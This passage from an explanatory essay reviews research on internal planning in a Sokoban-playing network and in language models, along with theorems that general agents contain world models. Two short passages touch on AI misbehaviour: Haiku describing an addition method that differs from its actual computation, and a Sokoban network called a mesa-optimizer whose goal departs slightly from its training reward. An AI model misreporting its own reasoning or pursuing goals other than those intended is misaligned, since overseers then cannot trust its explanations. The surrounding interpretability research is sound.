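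They guessed that a plan in this network would consist of small pieces of information attached to individual squares, and trained linear probes to read two of them:

- whether the player will step onto this square in the future and, if so, from which direction it will next do so
- whether the player will push a box off this square in the future and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

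Each probe predicts one of the four directions or "never", using only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. The predicted directions can be drawn on the board as arrows.

The probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board itself. This comparison alone is weak evidence about how the information arose, because a linear probe can't solve a Sokoban level. But the probe on the activations can't solve one either. It has only 160 parameters and receives the activations for a single square, so the network itself must compute where a box will go. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

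Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels and used them to correctly predict over 90% of box movements up to 50 steps in advance. In Leela's network, by comparison, look-ahead seemed to fade at about seven moves.

Bush and colleagues designed levels to test whether the network evaluates its plans, and watched how the arrows changed in them. In one level, the arrows first led a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box and its target. After a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that kept the corridor open. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target, which was the only target one of them could reach. The arrows for the other box then switched to a different target.

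These examples suggest that the network detects when a plan won't work. But they are few and the experimenters selected them, so they are weaker evidence than a measurement over many ordinary levels. One such measurement covers 1,000 episodes in which the network received five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks. The arrows matched the later moves increasingly well over those ticks, although the player stood still and the board stayed the same.

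The probes also help to explain the loops. The network tends to delay by looping when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during the delay. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the decoded plan's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false predictions and is 100% for a perfect match. The average score was 51% when a loop began, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 otherwise.

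### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to test whether they influence behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without edits, the network took the short route. They added the probe's numbers for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction to the activations where the long route begins. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using random numbers.

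| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between sets of random numbers. With only two routes available, almost any edit that disturbs the short one may send the player along the other. The results for boxes in layer 3 are more convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

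Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they tried to change the direction of a push in ordinary positions from hard levels. This worked in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new push would have left a box stuck against a wall. When they tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the rate rose to 82.5%. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

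Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network may not have followed the inserted bad plan because they had edited only one square. The activations for the surrounding squares still represented the old plan and may have overridden the edit, so the result doesn't establish that the network rejects bad plans.

Edits to the player's own path worked in at most 20.7% of cases in this test, far less often than in the levels that Bush and colleagues designed. This is probably because the player is often pushing a box in ordinary play, and the plan for the box then largely determines where the player goes. In the designed levels, the player was choosing how to walk to the boxes.

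Bush and colleagues also saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, which fits the view that the network uses extra time to improve its plans. But the correlation doesn't establish this, since a network that is getting better at Sokoban is likely to improve in many ways at once.

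Probes and edits therefore support the claim that the network has plans and follows them, but they don't show how it arrives at a plan. Bush and colleagues thought the process resembled a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used "search" to mean only generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in that sense.

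### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study. They didn't need probes, because many single channels represent a direction. If a "push right" channel has a high activation at some square, the network will push a box right from that square. They call these *path channels*. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 20 track the paths of boxes, 10 track the path of the player and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 represent information such as the positions of targets or the very next move, or have no clear meaning.

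Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and the information then moves to a short-term channel.

The kernels that connect these channels build the path. Take the "push right" channel along one row of the board, and write *r(x)* for its activation at column *x*. Leaving out many details, each update has the form

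$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = r(x) + a\,r(x-1) + b\,r(x+1) - w(x)$$

The term with *a* extends a path forward. If the plan is to push a box right from column *x* − 1, the box will land on column *x*, and the kernel raises the activation there. The term with *b* extends a path backward, since a box that must move right from column *x* + 1 could have come from column *x*. The last term, *w(x)*, stands for a negative contribution at walls and other places where the path has to stop. Similar kernels connect channels for different directions, so a path can turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

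When several directions compete for the same square, the short-term channels suppress one another and the strongest remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, until the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the experimenters removed the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

### A dead end and a detour

A simplified version of a level that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed shows how these parts work together. A target lies at the bottom of a vertical corridor. Halfway up, a passage leads left to the box. At the top, another passage leads left but ends at a wall. In this example, the player can always get behind the box.

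Kernels that read the board start paths by activating path channels next to the box and next to the target. The box is in the lower passage, so one path begins there with "push right". Another begins with "push down" on the square above the target.

The path from the box extends to the right, and the path from the target extends backward up the corridor. At the junction, the path from the target could turn into the lower passage, where the box is, but it continues upward because the weights for going straight are larger. At the top it has to turn, and it extends leftward through the upper passage in the "push right" channel.

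The path runs into the wall at the end of the upper passage, where the "push right" channel receives a strong negative value. The kernels that extend a path then spread this negative value back along it, to the top of the corridor and down to the junction.

The network reroutes its plan when the branch that leads up the corridor weakens and no longer suppresses the branch into the lower passage. The lower branch then grows leftward until it meets the path coming from the box, which completes the plan. The player can now push the box right to the corridor and then down to the target.

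To test whether the negative values cause the rerouting, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the wall to be positive in the full version of this level. The network no longer backtracked, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They then made the same kind of change in positions from 512 levels in which a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. This stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The lower figure is unsurprising because short-term paths can also weaken when they lose to a competing direction.

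The experimenters also tested how much the path channels matter overall. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier computation, but let the channels respond afresh to the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the 37 others. Part of the difference could come from group size, so they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The network therefore relies much more on memory in the path channels than on memory elsewhere, although it doesn't rely on the path channels alone.

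Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels, extension kernels and competition between directions. In the network the team studied most closely, the competition had formed after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

### Stretching a plan across a larger board

If this account of the mechanism is right, it should help explain where the network fails and how to repair it. The training levels measured 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. The network's output stage works only at that size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a much simpler one that reads the next move from the last layer. Without further training, the network then solved 64 of 484 levels from a public collection, each more than 10 squares in both dimensions.

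The network solved the dead-end level on a 20-by-20 board but failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that activation in the path channels faded as a path grew, so a plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend paths by a constant, the network solved the 40-by-40 level.

A made-up example shows why this works. If each extension passes on 85% of the activation, only about 9% is left after 15 squares (0.85¹⁵ ≈ 0.09). Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor to 1.02, so the activation no longer fades along the path. It doesn't grow indefinitely either, because the network limits how large an activation can become.

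Taufeeque and colleagues report the factor inconsistently. The main text gives it as 1.4, but in the detailed report 1.2 solves the level, while 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack. The detailed report seems more likely to be right because it includes recordings of both outcomes. In either case, the repair relied on knowing which weights extend a path, so it tests that knowledge more strictly than describing the network's behaviour after the fact would.

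### Planning with part of a transition model

The network learned parts of a transition model from reward alone. Its extension kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, and its stopping signals encode that a box can't enter a wall. The label "model-free" describes how the network was trained, so it doesn't rule out this kind of learned knowledge.

The network also uses these pieces as a planner should. Like the planner that passed Test 2 in the two-room example, it stores single steps, here of one square each, and joins them into routes through levels it has never encountered. Memorised routes are therefore a much less plausible explanation here than memorised combinations are in chess. This also answers, at least in part, the rule-based explanation of the network's behaviour. The network relies on simple local rules, but those rules build, test and revise a sequence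 of future pushes.

The transition model is incomplete. A full one would give the whole board after each push, including the new positions of the player and the other boxes, but the path channels represent routes on the current board. The examples from Bush and colleagues suggest that the network accounts for some interactions, such as a box that would block a corridor, but the known kernels don't fully explain how. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes leads to a different plan.

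Evaluation is the weakest of the three conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues now liken the path activations to stored values, because positive and negative signals travel along a path and the stronger path wins. But these activations don't represent how long a route is. In one experiment, the team started the network with two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Short routes normally connect sooner, so a preference for the route that connects first looks like a preference for short routes.

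The network keeps routes that connect, abandons routes that hit obstacles and lets the rest compete. It doesn't estimate the total reward from each plan and pick the highest, so it may not meet a strict definition of search. It still counts as offline planning as defined here, because the network evaluates sequences of pushes from squares that the boxes haven't reached, and can do so while the player stands still. This is decision-time planning, since the result guides the next moves.

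The plan is only partly detached. A push 40 steps ahead isn't happening now or visible on the board, but the board that prompts the plan stays in full view. A planner that had to remember the level would be closer to Gärdenfors's chimpanzee. The plan is also tied to particular responses, unlike a jay's record of its caches, because the main use of an activation for "push right" at a square is to produce that push.

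Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. They say its existence settles whether such systems can be agents. They point out that the network prefers whichever route connects first, which differs slightly from what it was rewarded for in training. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the "goal" is only to join boxes to targets on a grid, and nothing suggests that the network could pursue it by any other means.

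### Other networks, other games and automated researchers

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one design playing one game. Taufeeque and colleagues also examined a DRC with a single layer and a single tick. Its plans were less accurate, especially far ahead, but they improved with thinking steps, and the network also walked in loops. Probes decoded future box movements from a ResNet about as well as from the full DRC. The ResNet built its plan from layer to layer within one pass and started again at each move, so it couldn't improve a plan by waiting. A network can therefore represent a long plan without recurrence, but recurrence lets it continue working on one.

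For other games, the evidence is mostly behavioural. Guez and colleagues found that the DRC learned quickly in a game of keys and locked boxes, in simple mazes and in a version of Pac-Man, and did well on five Atari games. Rule-based behaviour could explain good scores in these games, as it could in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report what they call preliminary probing results from the Pac-Man game, and leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban may be unusually favourable, because its rules are local and the DRC's activations have the same layout as the board.

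In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung used the findings of Bush and colleagues to test a group of AI agents that carry out research together. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans, but withheld the published answers and web access. Du and Chung had divided the original findings into 11 parts, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%) across three runs.

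The agents did best at using probes to find representations of future actions. They did worse at showing how plans develop and at editing plans to change behaviour, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

This gives only modest support to the original findings. The scoring measured agreement with the 2025 paper, so a result that contradicted the paper would have counted as a failure even if it was correct. The paper may also have been in the underlying language models' training data, although rival systems scored only 6.1% to 19.2%, which suggests that recall alone wasn't enough. And Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. The four extra networks that Taufeeque and colleagues examined are better evidence that the DRC reliably learns to plan in this way.

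## Planned words in language models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its basic training teaches it only to predict the next token, so it could in principle write a whole poem without representing any later word, much as Othello-GPT can produce a whole game one legal move at a time. But some words depend on what comes after them. English speakers choose "an" over "a" when the next word is "accountant", and a line that has to rhyme is usually better if the writer chooses the rhyming word before starting the line.

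Many models also write a plan before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. The model receives this text as input when it writes the next token, so it can follow the plan without any hidden representation of the future. The written steps may also differ from what the model computes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described carrying the one, but its activations combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. A written plan is therefore poor evidence of hidden planning, which researchers have to look for in the activations.

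### A rabbit at the end of the line

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. The imitation is imperfect, so they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing the features' contributions in Haiku itself.

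Researchers gave the language model Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, using the rhyme and the topic to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the last word.

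When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" also disappeared, because the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a". The experimenters found this link by tracing the computation back from "like". In a test that replaced both candidates with "green", the change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

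The experimenters also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases Haiku ended its line with the inserted word, even if it didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

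Inserting a feature for a word at the line break shows that Haiku can write towards that word. Only the suppression experiments show that it uses a word it has represented there by itself, and these cover few examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. Because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, outside researchers have had to look for planned words in other models.

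### Forward and backward planning

Two studies from 2026 divide this kind of planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word, or a property such as its rhyme, and this representation causes that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the words leading up to it. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the end of Haiku's line, which is evidence of forward planning. It also removed "like", which is evidence of backward planning.

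Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why decoding a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show forward or backward planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many tokens ahead, but the task needs no planning. They also give an example of forward planning without backward planning. As a model reads "The capital of Texas", a representation of Austin may become active and later cause the model to write "Austin". That representation plays no part in choosing the next word, which is "is" whatever the capital. Only backward planning counts as look-ahead in the sense used for chess, because it requires the future word to influence the present choice.

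### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

In January 2026, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported both kinds of planning in 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They avoided the expensive training of a second network. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines of each kind and added the difference to a new line:

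$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

Each *x̄* is an average activation at one layer and one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. The experimenters added *s* only at that position and let the model write the second line normally. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced correct rhymes without steering.

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model finished second lines, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", without the first line or the last word, and asked it to complete them. If the model had built the line to reach its rhyme, the remaining words should still suggest that rhyme to a reader who doesn't know that one is due. In every model, the completions belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. For lines written under steering, completions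 matched the new rhyme about as often as completions of ordinary lines matched the original one.

A second task used questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering the model towards the other noun at the question mark changed how often it wrote "a" or "an". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with only a billion parameters.

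Their evidence for forward planning in poems is weaker than it looks. In all the models, steering worked when applied to the last word of the first line, which the model had already processed. Changing "sick" to "pain" at that point changes the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with. A model that retrieved this word only at the end of the second line, without planning ahead, would respond in the same way.

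The test with the missing last word is better because it measures whether the line prepares the rhyme, but it doesn't show how early the preparation starts. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers found two attention heads that carried 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the choice of words only towards the end. In one of the four examples, steering replaced "every trick" with "sun and rain", so the preparation was about two words long.

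### An accountant needs "an"

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more restrained conclusion in April. They asked five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to take the noun into account before writing the article. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the larger of the other two did better than the smaller.

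In a similar task about how many dogs were left, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that the answer was one but wrote "there are 1 dog", so the failures didn't come simply from not knowing the next word.

In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the activity of these features by five greatly improved its choice of article, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but doing the same to randomly chosen features didn't help. The middle-sized models therefore seem to have much of the mechanism, but activate it too weakly or too rarely.

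To test whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, because the two words so often occur together, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planned noun's features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote an article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is hard to extend to the dog sentences, where "is" agrees with a number that the model has just calculated.

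Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets were mostly negative. Given 985 first lines, the largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, features that mark the approaching end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and activated those of another rhyme, the new rhyme appeared about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

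The steering also changed earlier words in the second line. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the experimenters removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the changes had done so, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line, but it did so about equally often after both.

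In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word before it was due, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote the whole phrase leading to the word. This is backward planning over a few words rather than a whole line.

### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui (May 2026) distinguished information that a probe can read from information that a model uses in *Where's the Plan?*. They trained linear probes on activations at the line break to predict the last word of the second line, on average eight tokens later. These probes did far better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which were no better than guessing from word frequencies. In all three model families they studied, the advantage of probing at the line break rather than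 at the first word of the new line grew with model size.

They then patched activations at one position at a time, using activations from a first line with a different ending. Replacing "fright" with "fear", for example, could produce "and hoped that someone would appear". For some of the 14 models, the table gives the percentage of completions with the substituted rhyme when they patched every layer at that position.

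| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. Replacing one layer at a time showed that the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line in early layers and on the line break from about layer 30. Replacing the most effective single layer at the line break produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break recovered about 90% of that effect. In the other models, a probe could often read the rhyme at the line break, but changing that information had almost no effect.

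These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, and the 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The gap between 67% and figures near zero is still too large to be due to chance, and steering with average differences gave the same pattern. But even in the largest Gemma-3 model, the line break may encode only the requirement to rhyme with *fright*, not a chosen word. Ma and Rui tested whether the final rhyme changed, not whether the earlier words led up to it, so their positive result is evidence only of forward planning.

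### Why the studies disagree

The January and April studies disagree partly because they measured different things. For articles, Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changed how often a model wrote "an", while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model wrote "an" when it should. A model with a weak mechanism can pass the first test and fail the second. The steering in the January study may also have changed the article directly. Its vector was the average difference between questions about two nouns that need different articles, so it could have encoded the article "an" as well as the answer "eye".

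For couplets, the January test removed the first line and compared the completions with chance, so it could detect even slight preparation. The April test kept steering the model towards the new rhyme and measured whether the rewritten line helped any further, so it could easily miss a small contribution from the line. Both results are compatible with models that prepare the last few words of a line, or favour slightly suitable words throughout, without composing the whole line around its ending.

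Where a feature is inserted can change how the result should be interpreted. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Haiku result in two open models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. Inserting a feature for "around" at the last position of the prompt raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while inserting it anywhere else had no effect. The pattern resembled Haiku's, but the last position came immediately before the rhyme word rather than before the line containing it. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, changing only the next word isn't forward planning. In a corrected version from July, Jacopin acknowledges that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

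Jacopin also tried six other methods of redirecting the rhyme, including steering vectors, but all failed. Similar vectors worked in the January study, so a failed intervention may be due more to the prompt, or to the position or strength of the change, than to the model.

The models also differ. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only when the last word was due, so this model seems to have improvised the rhyme. Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest undecided.

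In one of the planned tasks, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which programmers write as element 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the experimenters suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and this change is the informative result. Nainani and colleagues also require the later word to disappear, but that adds little here because a closed bracket leaves no place for the "1".

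Size alone doesn't explain where models store a rhyme, since the Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters showed no causal effect at the line break and the Gemma-3 model with 27 billion did. Further training to follow instructions seems to strengthen planning. It raised most of the measures in the January study, and without it Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised problems in the programming tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that basic training does little to reward planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even if the model predicted "a". Planning may help more when a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

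Together, the studies support the view that many models plan a few words ahead. But the evidence that a model shapes most of a line around a word it has already chosen still comes mainly from Haiku.

### Probing for the path not taken

Haiku represented both "habit" and "rabbit", although it wrote only one of them. In *Before the Choice* (preprint, November 2026), Sion looked for representations of unchosen alternatives in a task closer to the rats' mazes. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small network of paths with rewards at the ends, then chose the first step by replying only "A" or "B". A probe on the activations from just before the answer identified the second stop on the path the model didn't choose.

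Each test paired two versions of a network that differed in the unchosen path, and the probe had to be right in both. With six candidates, random guessing would score 1/36, or about 0.028. Sion registered the criterion in advance, finalized the probe and ran it once on 293 new pairs, where it scored 0.020. A simple baseline scored 0.195 using seven features of the text and the model's answer, without any activations. The probe had to beat this baseline and three others, but it beat only one of the four.

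The model may still have represented the unchosen path despite this failure. The probe identified each stop by an arbitrary label, represented out of context, and later checks found that it couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. Other probes read the model's choice from the same activations with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the activations did contain readable information about the task.

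Sion then represented each label by the activations at the point where the model read it, and the score on pairs rose to about 0.69. But each network had only two possible second stops, one on each path. A decoder that identified the chosen stop and then output the other one scored 0.818, so a score of 0.69 didn't require separate information about the unchosen path.

A redesigned task ruled out this trick by keeping the chosen path fixed and swapping which of two continuations on the unchosen path led to a reward. The new probe passed its checks, identifying the first stop on the chosen path 88.6% of the time and the chosen continuation 75.6% of the time. It identified the continuation on the unchosen path 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). When the swapped rules came earlier in the prompt, this figure was 70.3%.

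The 52.1% result is more informative than the original failure because the probe could read comparable facts about the chosen path. But it comes from an exploratory analysis of one model, one kind of probe and one position in the text. The model might store the alternative elsewhere or in a form the probe can't read. It might also choose correctly by working backwards from the larger reward without ever representing the middle of the other path, which would be a form of planning this test can't detect.

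### A planned rhyme and a planned route

A planned word is a fairly good example of a decoupled representation. Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features represent the word itself and aren't specific to planning. The same "accountant" feature can respond to text about accountants and help to choose the article "an", so it isn't tied to one response. Haiku's "rabbit" is less clearly detached in Gärdenfors's sense, because although no rabbit appears in the first line, a carrot and the sound of "grab it" both prompt the idea of one.

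The case for offline planning is weaker. Gulz's criterion requires a planner to represent the actions as well as the goal. At the line break, Haiku represents the last word of the next line, but nobody has found that it also represents the words leading up to it there. It may choose each of those words as it comes, using what it has learned about words that tend to lead to an ending such as "rabbit", without working through the line first.

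The experiments also don't show that Haiku evaluates an ending by its consequences, as the Sokoban network does when it abandons a blocked route. Haiku may have chosen "rabbit" over "habit" because "rabbit" is more closely associated with carrots, not because it compared the lines that the two words would lead to. The rabbit experiment gives good evidence that the model represents the future and that this representation guides its choice, but it doesn't show whether the model worked out the ending or retrieved it.

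A closer parallel to the Sokoban experiments would use two endings that fit the first line equally well, one of which leads to a dead end several words later. Researchers could then check whether the features for that ending weaken before the model writes anything. They would also have to find and remove the representation of the dead end to see whether the rejected ending comes back.

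## Proofs that general agents must contain world models

Each experiment on an animal or network tests one particular system, and a probe that fails to find information can't rule out that the system holds it in another form. Some researchers have therefore started from what a system can do and proved what information it must contain, whatever its design.

### Every good regulator

The best-known early claim comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby concluded that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

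Conant and Ashby's theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby treat the list of responses to each state as the model, but the response may be the same for every state. For example, if it is always best to leave a valve open, a valve stuck open is a perfect regulator and counts as a model.

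Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, add that the original proof covers only regulators without needless complexity, despite the word "every" in its title. In their own version, every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial, and it is part of an interpretation that an observer can choose to adopt. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that a thermostat has a model of the room's temperature in the required sense, but argues that the 1970 theorem doesn't show that such a model is causally active or anticipates anything.

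### Changed environments and new goals

Two later theorems assume more demanding abilities. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The 2025 theorem concerns an agent that pursues many goals in an environment that stays the same, which requires less knowledge. Suppose a light always comes on at the same moment a bell rings. The transition probabilities may be identical whether the light triggers the bell or the bell triggers the light. An agent can pursue any goal in this environment without knowing which triggers the other, but it needs that knowledge to cope after someone disconnects the light.

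In the 2025 theorem, a "world model" is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given current state and action. It is not a representation of the current state, such as Othello-GPT's board. Richens and colleagues assume that these probabilities never change, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, always observes which state it is in, and has at least two actions.

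A goal requires the agent to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained into a longer goal, whose *depth* is the number of goals in the chain. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer.

An agent is defined by its performance, without reference to beliefs or reasoning. It qualifies if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

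The theorem states that the agent's policy, meaning its choice of action for each history and goal, determines an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, goals of depth 51 guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and goals of depth 201 guarantee an error of at most 0.05. An agent with δ = 0.9 may fail nine times out of ten at goals that could be achieved every time, yet goals of depth 501 still guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Even a very unreliable agent must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it meets the definition for long enough goals.

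The guarantee is weak for rare transitions. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.014 even for a perfect agent, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a door opens on 35% of pushes, and an experimenter wants to recover this figure from an agent's choices. The experimenter offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

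- press the left button, then push the closed door 20 times, with the door opening at most *k* times
- press the right button, then push the closed door 20 times, with the door opening more than *k* times.

The buttons only signal which alternative the agent is pursuing. The agent can return to the closed door as often as necessary, but it can't influence how often the door opens. To succeed as often as possible, it has to press the button for the more probable outcome. The experimenter repeats the question for different values of *k* and records only the first action.

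| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | A perfect agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | right |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | right |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | left |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | left |

The choice switches at *k* = 7, the median number of openings. Dividing 7 by the 20 attempts gives an estimate of 0.35. (The published algorithm first subtracts one half from 7, which gives 0.325.) Each attempt adds two links to the chain and the button adds one, so this goal has a depth of 41. At that depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.11.

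An imperfect agent can switch slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, the agent must choose the likelier alternative only when it is more than twice as likely as the other. It can therefore press either button at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, so it switches at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.30 and 0.40. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

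Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the procedure still worked reasonably well.

These agents learned an explicit transition model and used it to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model develops one.

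### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

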